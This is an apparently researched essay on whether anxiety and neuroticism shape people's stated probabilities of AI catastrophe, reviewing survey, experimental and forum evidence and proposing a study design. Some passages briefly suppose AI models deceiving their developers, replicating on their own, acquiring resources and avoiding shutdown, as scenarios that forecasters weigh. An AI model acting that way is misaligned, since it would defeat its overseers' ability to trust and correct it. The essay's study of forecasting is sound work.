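On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, who puts the chance of extinction within ten years above 50%, spoke at Harvard about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department, who raised counterarguments, and then took questions. Before and after the event, audience members gave their probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if AI companies could proceed largely unimpeded.

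Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, matched the before and after answers of 89 people, about half of those present. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their answer, 6 lowered it, and 54 chose the same one again. Pure noise should produce about as many falls as rises, so something about the event probably raised the figures.

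Trait anxiety does not rise in an hour, so it cannot explain the increase by itself. The audience may have learned something, but a frightening talk can also raise state anxiety, and listeners may feel some pressure to agree with the speaker. The differences by prior knowledge give some support to the learning explanation. Of the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject before, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, whereas none of the 10 self-described experts raised theirs and two lowered it. However, newcomers may also be easier to alarm or sway. Kestin and Soares did not measure anxiety or include a comparison group that answered twice without hearing the talk.

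The answer options limit what the study can show about stability. Respondents chose from seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each range to calculate means. If someone had moved from 41% to 59%, doubling their odds, the study would have recorded no change. A move from 39% to 41% would have counted as a rise from 30% to 50%. All probabilities below 5% fell under one option, so the XPT's AI experts and superforecasters would have been in the same category.

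The audience was also unusual. People chose to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their mean estimate before it began was about three times the 16.2% that AI researchers gave in 2023 on a similar question. Kestin and Soares adapted that question and added the assumption about unimpeded companies. There is no later survey of the audience to show whether the increase lasted.

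### One author's two figures

A change in someone's published figure can have little to do with new evidence about AI or with temperament. In 2025 an online forum author assigned a probability to each of a list of reasons for doubting an AI catastrophe, and arrived at a 37.5% probability of catastrophe. He calls this his inside view, a judgment of the arguments themselves. It seemed far too high to him, so he multiplied it by 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters gave low figures, and by 0.6 because AI developers and officials did not seem worried. This gave him an "all-things-considered" probability of 3.38%.

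The two figures differ by 2.8 in log-odds, more than the gap between the XPT's AI experts and superforecasters. The same man would sound alarmed or calm depending on the figure quoted. He also described the multipliers as Bayes factors, which should multiply the odds, not the probability. Multiplying the odds would have given 5.1%.

In his 2026 update, his inside view had risen only to 42.2%, but his all-things-considered figure was now 17.4%. He had decided that the failure of past predictions proved little, and he was no longer reassured by developers and officials, some of whom were now warning of disaster. He replaced the remaining multiplier with a weighted average of the superforecasters' median of 0.88% (weighted 60%) and his own inside view (weighted 40%).

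If he had kept his old method, his new inside view would have produced 3.8%. Nearly all of the increase therefore came from changing how he combined his own judgment with other people's. The deadline may have changed too, since the final probability in his earlier article was for 2040 and the update used a superforecaster median for 2050.

His history also shows why the reasons behind a figure matter. He admitted that he already believed the answer was between 1% and 5% before he did the calculation in 2025, and a commenter suspected that he might have chosen other multipliers if the result had fallen outside that range. A calm temperament could produce that pattern, but so could a sensible reluctance to trust a long chain of guesses.

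### What stability and change can show

Someone who says 20% every month for a year may have a steady temperament. They may equally have studied the arguments once, found them convincing, and seen no reason to change their mind. Worldviews also tend to last, which could keep the number stable, and a person who has given a number in public may keep repeating it to seem consistent. High reliability is therefore compatible with temperament affecting the number, but doesn't show that it does.

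Change after new evidence is more informative. The collaboration participant who went from 60% to 30% explained that public concern had made a slowdown more likely. Temperament alone would not have halved the figure in eight weeks. But an update is little help in judging whether someone started too high or too low, because temperament could have inflated both answers. If this person's disposition doubled their odds each time, the evidence alone would have taken them from 43% to 18%, which is the same change in log-odds.

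Large changes can also be reasonable. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow until 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. Someone who accepted both estimates and switched from expecting slow progress to expecting rapid progress should multiply their odds by more than five. Superforecasters had underestimated AI progress even more than other XPT participants, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, so some of them would have had good reason to revise their estimates substantially.

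Someone whose figure stays the same may have expected the news rather than ignored it. A consistent forecaster's current probability should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. The sceptic who started at 0.000001% applied this rule. They thought there was about a 50% chance that events over the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upward, so they raised their present figure tenfold.

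Observers can't always tell which way a piece of news should move someone. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants what they would believe if evaluators found by 2030 that AI models could replicate on their own, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Five concerned forecasters would have raised their figures by 5 to 20 percentage points, but another would have lowered theirs from 60% to 3%. Some of the concerned participants thought such a finding would provoke a policy response, or show that evaluators could detect the danger in time. It is therefore much better to ask people in advance what would change their minds than to judge their reactions afterwards.

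### How to ask again

A simple protocol needs three sessions.

| Session | What to ask | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| First | The probability, the reasons for it, and which events would change it, in which direction and by how much | Nothing yet |
| Two to four weeks later | The identical question, without showing the earlier answer, then one or two different wordings | The two identical questions, to estimate noise; the different wordings, to find out what the number refers to |
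| About six months later, or after major news | The identical question, with new reasons | The actual change with the change the person predicted |

A gap of two to four weeks is a compromise, because people remember a number they gave yesterday, but a longer wait gives them more time to learn something relevant. At the second session they should say whether they have learned anything relevant, preferably after giving their number. Asking how tense they feel at each session would also help. If the number rises and falls with their tension while their reasons stay the same, part of it probably reflects state anxiety.

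The standard deviation of the noise can be estimated from a person's two answers to the same question by taking their difference in log-odds and dividing it by √2. Answers of 10% and 20% give about 0.6, though an estimate from only two answers is very rough. Averaging several answers reduces the noise. If one answer has a reliability of 0.5, the average of three has a reliability of 0.75, provided that the errors are independent. In the example with a true correlation of 0.40, averaging three answers would raise the observed correlation with anxiety from 0.25 to 0.31.

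The question has to be repeated in identical words because small changes can alter its meaning. *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey* distinguishes the probability that AI progress will be rapid from the share of a future expert panel that will describe it as rapid. A consistent person could give different answers to these two questions. In a survey of AI researchers by Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, the share who gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on the question. Christiano gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover alongside a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. Anyone who found the two numbers in separate interviews might think he had doubled his estimate.

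The record of reasons should be specific enough to show whether a person's argument has changed even when their number hasn't. In *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that people with the same figure may have wildly different models of what will happen. He would rather ask what minimum policy a person thinks would prevent extinction. The first session can include that question too. If someone says 15% twice but first expects an international treaty to be necessary and later thinks ordinary product testing would be enough, their reading of the evidence has changed.

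If a public figure will not sit for three sessions, the closest substitute is a set of their dated statements about the same outcome, deadline and assumptions. Statements that give new reasons deserve more weight than repetitions of a well-known number, which may only show that the speaker remembers it.

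## Measure temperament: what anxiety and pessimism predict about risk estimates

Since the early 1980s, psychologists have studied whether anxious people overestimate risks, mostly by asking people how likely various misfortunes are to happen to them. Anxious people tend to give higher answers. In the larger surveys that report it, the correlation between anxiety and judged likelihood is between 0.2 and 0.3. There is much less evidence on dangers that threaten everyone.

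### Anxious patients and students before exams

In 1983 Gillian Butler and Andrew Mathews asked anxious patients, depressed patients and a comparison group to rate the likelihood of good and bad events. One of the bad events was a bus conductor being rude to someone who wanted change for a £5 note. Each event had two versions, one about the respondent and one about somebody else. Both groups of patients rated the bad events as more likely than the comparison group did, especially when the events would happen to them. The groups did not differ on good events. *Individual differences in risk aversion and anxiety* describes the difference on bad events as restricted to those happening to the self.

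This result does not isolate anxiety, because the depressed patients gave higher ratings than the anxious ones and many people have both conditions. Stöber (1997), in *Trait Anxiety and Pessimistic Appraisal of Risk and Chance*, adds that therapy sessions and hospital surroundings might bring bad events to mind.

Later clinical studies have produced conflicting results. Chau and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between risk perception, anxiety and paranoia*, cite an earlier comparison, with 21 to 52 people per group, in which people with generalised anxiety disorder rated bad events as more likely than healthy people did. But Hengen and Alpers (2019), in *What's the Risk?*, cite a small study that found no such difference. Both patients with anxiety disorders and non-anxious people overestimated rare risks and underestimated common ones.

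Butler and Mathews (1987), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Risk Perception*, studied 57 Oxford undergraduates without a diagnosis. The students answered a 48-item questionnaire, again about themselves and about other people. Some items concerned exams, such as the chance that this year's examiners would mark unusually severely, and others did not, such as the chance of accidentally damaging a borrowed tape recorder. All the students answered twice, four weeks apart, and 31 of them gave their second answers the day before a major exam.

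The exam group's state anxiety rose from 37 to 48 on a scale from 20 to 80, while the other students' anxiety hardly changed. Over the same month, the exam group's ratings of bad events rose relative to the other students' ratings, an effect equivalent to a correlation of about 0.29. Twenty students in the exam group answered again a week after the exam, before they knew their results, and both their anxiety and ratings of bad events had fallen.

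Students with high trait anxiety rated bad events as more likely to happen to them, and good events as less likely, whether or not they had an exam coming. They rated other people's chances almost the same as calmer students did. The overall pattern would be very unlikely to arise by chance alone (p < 0.0005), but the study was small, and the difference in ratings of bad events was not significant when Butler and Mathews tested it separately.

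### Sad news, fear and anger

Experiments that assign people to different moods at random can test whether mood affects their estimates. In 1983 Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky found that people who had read a newspaper account of someone's death gave higher estimates for all kinds of causes of death, whether or not they resembled the one in the story. A happy story lowered the estimates just as broadly. Gordon Bower found a similar increase for a range of disasters after using hypnosis to make people unhappy.

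These effects concern state rather than trait, so a retest would treat them as noise.

Other experiments have failed to shift estimates. Stöber ran two studies that used music to try to make some participants anxious. In the first, 68 students in Berlin listened to either Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring* or a calm ballade by Fauré, and then filled the gaps in 20 short first-person stories. In one story, somebody damages the narrator's bicycle while trying to steal it. The students chose how bad the damage was, from "a little" to "very much", and how often such things had happened to the narrator, from "once" to "quite often". They believed they were helping to prepare a study of creativity, so they had little reason to give the answers Stöber hoped for.

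In both studies, people with higher trait anxiety chose more pessimistic completions about how likely events were and how good or bad they would be. State anxiety, depression and the wish to make a good impression explained none of the variance. The finding on state anxiety does not overturn the Oxford result, because music is a much milder influence than a university final. Stöber's measure also differs from a forecast, because choosing how often a narrator's bicycle has come to harm is not the same as estimating a future risk.

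Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner argued in 2001 that fear and anger, though both negative, should affect risk estimates in opposite ways. Fear should make people pessimistic because it goes with feeling uncertain and powerless, while anger should make them optimistic because it goes with feeling certain and in control. If this is true of P(doom), a general questionnaire about negative emotion could miss both effects because they would cancel out.

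Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025) repeated three of the original experiments with 780 Americans recruited online. Their paper, *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, was a registered report, meaning the journal reviewed the plan before the results were in. The results supported the theory for optimism in general, for positive events and for ambiguous ones, but not for negative events or for people's willingness to take risks. An AI catastrophe is a negative event, so the replication gives no reason to expect angry people to state a lower probability of one.

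### Likelihood and harm

"Risk" can mean the chance that something happens or how bad it would be, and anxiety may affect one more than the other. Hengen and Alpers tested this in an online survey of 630 people, recruited mainly through psychology departments in German-speaking countries. About three quarters were women. Participants rated how likely they were to encounter spiders and snakes in places such as forests and cellars, and everyday situations that commonly cause worry. Separately, they rated how likely various bad outcomes would be if they did.

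| Temperament or fear | What participants judged the likelihood of | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of spiders | Meeting a spider | 0.04 |
| Fear of snakes | Meeting a snake | 0.07 |
| Trait anxiety | Everyday worrying situations | 0.29 |
| Tendency to worry | Everyday worrying situations | 0.26 |
| Dispositional optimism | Everyday worrying situations | −0.21 |
| Tendency to worry | Everyday situations turning out disastrously | 0.51 |
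| Fear of spiders | Panicking on meeting a spider | 0.84 |

People who were afraid of spiders did not expect to meet more of them than other people did. Fear of spiders correlated at 0.84 with expecting to panic on meeting one, but that expectation may be accurate, so the correlation is poor evidence of bias. Spider fear correlated much less, at 0.29, with expecting physical harm from spiders or snakes.

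Trait anxiety had almost no correlation with the estimated chance of meeting a spider, so anxious people were not simply choosing higher numbers throughout. A survey by So and colleagues supports this. They asked 445 adults in Hong Kong, recruited to match the population in age, sex and education, about 15 bad events and 10 neutral ones. With paranoia controlled for, anxiety correlated at 0.24 with the judged likelihood of the bad events and at 0.30 with their judged harm, but at only −0.02 with the judged likelihood of the neutral events.

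The correlation of 0.51 for disastrous outcomes suggests that worriers differ from others more in how they expect events to unfold than in whether they expect them to occur. A probability of AI catastrophe depends on both judgments, since a forecaster has to consider whether powerful AI will arrive and what will happen if it does. A worrier might agree with everyone else on the probability that it will arrive but give a much higher probability of catastrophe if it does. Asking for the two probabilities separately would reveal this difference.

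Optimism predicts risk estimates less well than anxiety does. Its correlation of −0.21 with estimates for everyday situations disappeared once Hengen and Alpers controlled for trait anxiety, and its correlation with the estimated chance of meeting a snake was only −0.09. It did help predict estimates of disastrous outcomes after they controlled for worry, adding about 5% to the explained variance. Anxiety and pessimism overlap so much that an analyst should not count them as independent influences. In this sample, high worriers scored about one and a half standard deviations lower on optimism than everyone else.

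### Neuroticism during the COVID-19 pandemic

Rating scales from "very unlikely" to "very likely" don't show what probability people have in mind. A study of the COVID-19 pandemic is closer to the question of P(doom), because its participants stated chances from 0 to 100%. In *How personality traits shape susceptibility to mental distress in times of crisis*, Angrisani, Atella and colleagues (2026) followed 4,030 American adults who had filled in a personality questionnaire before the pandemic. In up to 34 surveys between March 2020 and July 2023, participants estimated their chances over the next three months of dying from the virus, losing their job because of it and running out of money because of it.

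People with higher neuroticism gave higher figures for all three. The gap was widest when infections were high and narrowed only gradually through late 2022 and afterwards. The other four major personality traits had small and inconsistent effects. Angrisani and colleagues plot the gap in percentage points per standard deviation of neuroticism but don't give the numbers in the text, so the study is more useful for the direction and timing of the effect than for its size.

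The gap could have widened during each wave even if neuroticism had the same influence throughout. When infections rise, everyone has reason to state a higher probability, and the same change in log-odds then makes a bigger difference in percentage points. For example, multiplying the odds by 1.2 adds about one point to a probability of 5% and about three points to a probability of 20%. The analysis would have to use log-odds to show whether danger made temperament matter more.

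If neurotic people gave more fifty-fifty answers, that could also have widened the gap, since few adults had close to an even chance of dying from the virus within three months.

Some of the participants' behaviour suggests that their risk estimates reflected what they believed. More neurotic people avoided public places more, but this difference was no longer statistically significant once Angrisani and colleagues controlled for perceived risk. More neurotic people also wore masks and washed their hands more often, but perceived risk explained little of that.

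### Whether anxiety comes first

A correlation between anxiety and risk estimates may arise because believing the risk is high makes people anxious, rather than because anxious people give higher estimates. Someone who concludes from the arguments that humanity has ten years left has good reason to feel tense, and their score on an anxiety questionnaire will reflect that belief.

The studies differ in how well they deal with this:

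- The surveys by Hengen and Alpers and by So and colleagues measured anxiety and risk estimates together, so their correlations at a single point in time cannot show which came first.
- Johnson and Tversky changed people's mood before asking for estimates. This shows that mood can influence estimates, but only over a short period.
- Angrisani and colleagues measured neuroticism before the pandemic, so fear of the virus cannot have raised the scores.

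Measuring temperament early doesn't rule out a common cause, however. Angrisani and colleagues note that neurotic people may have less secure jobs or live in denser cities, in which case their higher estimates could be partly correct. The analysis controlled for age, income and other demographics, but not for physical health, which affects a person's actual chance of dying from the virus.

So and colleagues questioned their participants again after three months to find out whether anxiety comes before high risk estimates or after them. Of the original 445, 296 gave usable answers. The researchers tested whether initial anxiety predicted later risk estimates among people with the same initial estimates, and whether initial estimates predicted later anxiety among people who were equally anxious at first. People who were more anxious at the start later judged bad events to be more harmful, but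 not more likely. The effect on judged harm disappeared when the researchers controlled for depression. Higher estimates of likelihood did not predict more anxiety three months later.

Both null results deserve some weight, because this is the only one of these studies that tested both directions over time. But they count less against a lasting disposition than they seem to, because the method detects only influences that are still causing change. If someone has been anxious since childhood, anxiety may have raised their risk estimates long before the first survey, and there is no reason to expect it to raise them further over the next three months. Three months may also be too short to detect an effect, and the anxiety questionnaire measured recent symptoms rather than a lasting tendency.

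Reverse causation is probably a bigger problem for P(doom) than for everyday risks. Expecting a bus conductor to be rude is unlikely to change anyone's personality, but believing for years that AI will kill your children might well make you more anxious in general. Optimism questionnaires have the same problem, since someone who expects to die within a decade can't honestly say they are hopeful about their future. Low estimates are affected too, because someone who has decided that AI is harmless has one less thing to worry about.

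### Risk to oneself and risk to everyone

Nearly all this evidence is about the respondent's own life. In the Oxford study, trait anxiety made almost no difference to ratings of what would happen to other people. If that holds generally, anxious people might overestimate their own chance of losing a job and still judge the chance of human extinction as accurately as anyone else.

The Oxford study is too small to be conclusive. With 57 people, it would miss a true correlation of 0.25 about half the time. Its questions about another person also described a specific stranger, such as a student called Sam, and none involved a death, whereas extinction would kill the respondent and everyone they love as well as strangers.

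Two explanations of the Oxford result lead to different expectations about estimates of extinction risk. One is that anxious students were partly right about themselves. Someone who panics in exams is more likely to misread a question, but has no reason to think Sam is too. If so, little bias would carry over to estimates of extinction risk, because a person's nerves don't affect whether AI kills everyone.

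Butler and Mathews prefer an explanation based on memory. They suggest that people with high trait anxiety have a large, well-connected store of threatening information, mostly about themselves, and that bad events seem more likely when examples come easily to mind. Such people would have little stored about Sam's exam. But someone who has spent years reading about how AI could go wrong has stored a lot of threatening information about it, which anxiety could make easier to recall. If this explanation is right, temperament would affect P(doom) most among people who know the subject well.

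Johnson and Tversky's experiment and Bower's experiment with disasters are some evidence that emotion can affect judgments of risks to people in general. The exam group in Oxford also gave higher ratings for bad events happening to others as the exam approached. These are all effects of passing mood, though, and do not show that a lasting trait also affects judgments of risks to other people.

If anxiety mainly affects judgments of personal danger, it should correlate more strongly with a 25-year-old's estimate of the chance of extinction within ten years, which would include their own death, than with a 70-year-old's estimate for 2080 to 2100, when they will almost certainly already be dead. Researchers could test this by asking the same people about both periods and about their own chance of dying because of AI.

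### Which questionnaire to use

The best single choice is the trait scale of the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory, because new results could be compared with those of Butler and Mathews, Stöber, and Hengen and Alpers, who all used it. It has 20 statements, each scored from 1 to 4. Hengen and Alpers' sample averaged about 41, with a standard deviation of about 12, so a score of 53 would be one standard deviation above that group's average. The Oxford students averaged about 37, so the same score would be further above their average.

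The person should also fill in the inventory's state scale on the same day. Stöber cites correlations of up to 0.70 between state and trait scores, so an analyst who measures only one may be detecting the effect of the other. A short depression questionnaire is worth adding because depression accounted for the effect on harm in Hong Kong.

A neuroticism scale from a general personality questionnaire is a good alternative, especially if the person filled one in years ago. Angrisani and colleagues used a 44-item questionnaire that measures five traits, and scores on these traits correlated between 0.70 and 0.82 from one measurement to the next. The usual measure of pessimism is the Life Orientation Test, which has ten statements. Old scores are better than new ones for anyone who already has strong views on AI. If no old scores exist, a relative or old friend could describe what the person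 was like before they became interested in AI.

### What size of effect to expect

It is reasonable to expect a correlation of 0.2 to 0.3 between trait anxiety and how likely people think bad events are in their own lives. For a danger to everyone, the evidence supports a lower guess, perhaps 0 to 0.2, before considering any studies of AI. The table shows what such correlations would mean in a group where the average person says 5%, again assuming that log-odds have a standard deviation of 2.

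| Correlation | Two standard deviations calmer than average | One calmer | One more anxious | Two more anxious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.4% | 4.1% | 6.0% | 7.3% |
| 0.2 | 2.3% | 3.4% | 7.3% | 10.5% |
| 0.3 | 1.6% | 2.8% | 8.8% | 14.9% |

These are averages, and individuals would vary so widely around them that a very anxious person might still give a very low figure.

Effects of this size are hard to detect in the groups that forecast AI catastrophe. A study needs about 190 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2, and nearly 800 for a correlation of 0.1. The XPT had 169 participants, of whom only about 30 were AI specialists. Finding no link with anxiety in a study of that size would be weak evidence that none exists.

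Effects of this size are also too small to explain the largest disagreements. The XPT's AI experts and superforecasters differed by 2.1 in log-odds on extinction by 2100. If the correlation is 0.2, which here implies that each standard deviation of anxiety adds 0.4 to the log-odds, the experts would have to be on average more than five standard deviations more anxious than the superforecasters to explain the whole gap. With a correlation of 0.3, the difference would have to be three and a half standard deviations. The high worriers in Hengen and Alpers' survey, whom the researchers selected for scores typical of an anxiety disorder, were about two standard deviations above the other participants in trait anxiety.

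## Look for the same link in views of AI

Nobody appears to have published a correlation between trait anxiety and a stated probability that AI will cause human extinction. A few researchers have measured personality and views of AI in the same people, but nearly all asked about attitudes (how favourably people regard AI) or worries (how strongly they agree with statements like "I worry that AI is very bad"). Neither is a substitute for asking people for a probability. Amodei, for example, runs a company that builds AI and presumably thinks well of the technology, yet he puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10–25%.

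Researchers who study disagreement among experts have also paid little attention to temperament. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) uses a survey to investigate why estimates range from Yampolskiy's 99% to LeCun's practically zero. It focuses on how familiar the experts were with AI safety ideas.

### Worry that AI will take over

Guingrich and Graziano's *P(doom) versus AI optimism* (2025) uses "P(doom)" to mean extreme negative attitudes to AI, and does not report anyone's estimated probability of AI catastrophe. Hedrih's *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (2026) reports that Guingrich and Graziano recruited 402 US residents aged 18 to 65 through Prolific in June 2023. They randomly assigned some participants to talk to one of three chatbots (ChatGPT, Replika or Anima) for at least ten minutes before the survey, while the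 others only took the survey. Most participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world".

Guingrich and Graziano found that people with higher neuroticism or more loneliness took a less favourable view of AI's large-scale impact. Agreeable people, those who rated their social skills and self-esteem highly, and those more familiar with technology took a more favourable view. The abstract gives the direction of these links but not their strength. With 402 participants, a correlation of only 0.1 would be statistically significant, so readers can infer little from the direction alone about how much neuroticism matters. The ten-item questionnaire covered five traits, with only two items for neuroticism. Such a rough measure would weaken any correlation.

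The chat with a bot probably made little difference. According to *P(doom) Versus AI Optimism*, a summary of the paper by the consultancy OwnYourAI, the chat did not change attitudes to AI, although people who had just used a chatbot were less interested in talking to another one. The summary deserves limited trust because it also contains a suspiciously neat success story about an unnamed company.

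Even a strong correlation between neuroticism and agreement with "I worry that AI will take over the world" would be hard to interpret. Questionnaires measure neuroticism partly by how much people say they worry, so some of the correlation would come from the overlap between the questions. Two people might both put the chance of a takeover at 2% but give different worry ratings because one is more anxious. In April 2023, the research group Rethink Priorities avoided this problem by using separate questions about worry and extinction risk in a poll of 2,444 American adults.

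Studies of "AI anxiety" have the same problem, but worse. The usual questionnaire has 21 items, and the examples in *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* include fearing that AI will replace someone's job and finding humanoid AI scary. *Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German* defines AI anxiety as fear of the changes AI may bring to one's own life. Someone could score high because they are anxious about everything, or because they are a calm translator who expects to lose their job to AI. If AI anxiety turned out to predict P(doom), this would mostly show that people who fear AI in one way also fear it in another.

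### Attitudes towards AI

*Attitudes towards AI* (Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues, 2024), the best-reported study of personality, found almost no link between neuroticism and views of AI. The researchers developed a 12-item questionnaire that measures attitudes from aversion to enthusiasm. When 150 German students answered it twice, about a month apart, their scores correlated at 0.80. The researchers then gave it and a 44-item personality questionnaire to 298 Americans, after preregistering the prediction that neurotic people would have more negative attitudes.

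| Trait | Correlation with a favourable attitude to AI |
|---|---|
| Neuroticism | −0.07 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.08 |
| Extraversion | 0.04 |
| Openness to experience | 0.14 |
| Agreeableness | 0.22 |
| Tendency to believe conspiracy theories | −0.22 |

The correlation with neuroticism was −0.07, which was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.18 to 0.04. Correcting for measurement error would strengthen it only to about −0.09 if both questionnaires have a reliability of 0.8. After controlling for the other traits, age and gender, neurotic people had slightly more favourable attitudes, though this too could easily have been chance.

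Neurotic people in this sample were also much less agreeable (the two traits correlated at −0.53). A study that looks at neuroticism alone could therefore pick up an effect of agreeableness, which may partly explain what Guingrich and Graziano found. Stein and colleagues suggest that agreeable people tend to trust those who build AI, while people drawn to conspiracy theories do not. Trust could plausibly affect P(doom) too, since the danger depends partly on how companies and governments behave. If it does, trusting people may give lower figures than suspicious people, even if neither group is especially calm or anxious.

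Studies of students in the health professions give a more mixed picture:

- In *Nursing Students' Personality Traits and Their Attitude toward Artificial Intelligence*, students high in neuroticism had more negative attitudes. So did agreeable students, which is the reverse of what Stein and colleagues found.
- In *The relationship between medical students’ attitudes toward artificial intelligence and their personality*, neuroticism correlated at −0.26 with a scale of negative attitudes among 253 students in China. Taken literally, neurotic students had fewer reservations about AI. But agreeable and open students scored higher on both the positive and the negative scale, so a high score on the negative scale probably meant few reservations. In that case the neurotic students had more of them.
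- In *Personality, usage, and perceptions of AI in medical education*, also from China, more neurotic students were slightly more concerned about data privacy and security.

None of these students gave a probability of catastrophe. *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?* (Jovančević, Cvetković and colleagues, 2026) came somewhat closer by including views of ChatGPT as a threat to humanity. The study measured Emotionality, a trait similar to neuroticism, in 472 people in Serbia. Its abstract links concern about existential threats to negative attitudes towards AI in general and does not mention Emotionality.

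Attitudes to AI may be only a rough guide to beliefs about superhuman AI. For *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity*, Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) asked 159 Americans about both. Fear of the singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and starts improving itself, correlated at only −0.30 with a favourable attitude to AI.

This makes it impossible to infer much about fear of superhuman AI from the near-zero result for neuroticism. If neuroticism correlates at −0.07 with attitude and attitude correlates at −0.30 with fear, the correlation between neuroticism and fear could mathematically be anywhere from −0.93 to 0.97. Values near either end are unlikely, but researchers would have to measure the correlation to find out what it is. The link between neuroticism and P(doom) is even harder to infer, because fear of the singularity is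 not a probability estimate.

### Probabilities of deception by AI

In one study of personality, 325 participants did estimate the probability of scenarios from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence, in which AI becomes better at deceiving people as it becomes more intelligent. They also rated how plausible the scenarios were. Separately, they rated the risks of narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks.

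The researchers focused mainly on three antisocial traits called the Dark Triad: Machiavellianism (a manipulative and callous outlook), psychopathy and narcissism. Machiavellianism and psychopathy predicted the ratings of narrow AI even after controlling for neuroticism and the other four major personality traits. Among participants who said they knew something about machine learning, the Dark Triad was associated with views of the deception scenarios.

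The study's abstract reports no result for neuroticism. Stein and colleagues cite what appears to be the same study as evidence that neurotic people view narrow AI more negatively, but that finding concerns risk ratings rather than probabilities. So even the one study with a suitable kind of outcome leaves the question about anxiety open.

The results suggest that someone can rate AI as risky for reasons other than fear. Stein and colleagues note that people high in psychopathy may experience little anxiety. One speculative explanation is that people who manipulate others find it easy to imagine a machine doing the same. The result held in only part of the sample, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

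Estimating the probability of deception is also only one step in estimating the probability of catastrophe. Someone might think there is a 70% chance that advanced AI will deceive its developers and a 5% chance that this deception would lead to catastrophe, which gives a 3.5% chance of catastrophe by that route. Temperament could affect either estimate, but the earlier finding that worriers differ most in how they expect situations to turn out suggests that it would mainly affect the second.

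### Self-reports in a forum thread

In an online forum thread, someone proposed that people who are very worried about AI tend to be anxious homebodies who distrust strangers, and that unconcerned people tend to be calm, trusting thrill-seekers. The proposer asked people who had thought a lot about AI risk to describe themselves. Four descriptions, including the proposer's own, show how varied the answers were.

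| Concern about AI | Tolerance of risk in everyday life | Temperament or habits |
|---|---|---|
| About the same as Paul Christiano's | High | Very low neuroticism, calm in emergencies; used to play poker for a living |
| Medium to high | Medium | Nothing unusual; started a technology company |
| Medium | Low | Gave little personal information |
| High (the proposer) | Low | Prone to anxiety |

The former poker player described their concern about AI as extremely high by the standards of the general public, so a person can be very concerned without being anxious, at least by their own account. But this one case is compatible with a correlation of 0.3 or of zero, since many calm people would be concerned either way.

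Four people can't show whether a correlation exists. All four had read the hypothesis before answering, and the only one who reported being prone to anxiety had thought of it. Nobody reported low concern, so there were no sceptics, calm or anxious, to compare with the others. The labels are also ambiguous, because a level of concern called "medium" on a forum where many people expect disaster may be alarming elsewhere. Volunteers can also differ greatly from other informed people, as the Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed did.

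The template also covered risk tolerance, which differs from anxiety and from a tendency to overestimate danger. A climber may estimate the chance of a fall accurately and decide that the climb is worth it. Threads like this are good for finding people to interview. A self-description from someone with a high or low P(doom) is also useful, provided that they give it before hearing what it is supposed to explain.

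### A study that would fill the gap

A correlation of 0.15 is a sensible target, because it lies within the range that evidence on other hazards supports. The sample size for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation r, at the usual 5% significance level, is approximately

n = (2.80 / z)² + 3, where z = ½ ln( (1 + r) / (1 − r) )

For an observed correlation of 0.15, this gives about 350 people. If 0.15 is instead the true correlation, and reliability is 0.8 for the anxiety questionnaire and 0.5 for a single stated probability, researchers would observe only about 0.095 and would need about 870 people. Asking everyone for the probability twice and averaging the log-odds would raise the expected observed correlation to 0.11 and reduce the number of people needed to about 650.

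Some participants will drop out or answer carelessly. Stein and colleagues lost about 10% of their students between sessions and excluded 16% of their American participants for inattentive or implausible answers. At those rates, a study that needs 650 usable participants should recruit about 860.

| What to measure | When | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trait anxiety, neuroticism and optimism | First session, before any mention of AI | To test the main prediction without reminding people of AI |
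| Depression, numeracy, agreeableness, trust and cultural worldview | First session | To test other explanations of a correlation |
| Probability of AI extinction by a fixed date | Second session, two weeks later, and third session, a month after that | To average out noise |
| Probability that powerful AI arrives, and of extinction if it does | Third session, after the main question | To find out which judgment anxiety affects |
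| Probabilities of several hazards unrelated to AI | Second session, in random order with the AI question | To see whether any effect is specific to AI |
| State anxiety | Every session | To separate lasting temperament from passing mood |
| Knowledge of AI and of the arguments about its risks | End of the third session | To see whether the link differs between novices and well-informed people |

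For the main question, researchers could adapt one from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which asks for the probability that AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment within 100 years. Asking about extinction alone would be better, because people may disagree about what counts as disempowerment. Participants should type a number, see it restated as "1 in X", and have a chance to change it. Anyone who enters 0% or 50% should get the follow-up questions described earlier.

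The researchers should publish their analysis plan in advance, including how they will treat zeros on the log-odds scale. They should also report the correlation with and without the controls. If anxious people read more about AI disasters and give higher probabilities of catastrophe as a result, controlling for knowledge of AI would remove part of the effect of anxiety and make temperament look less important than it is.

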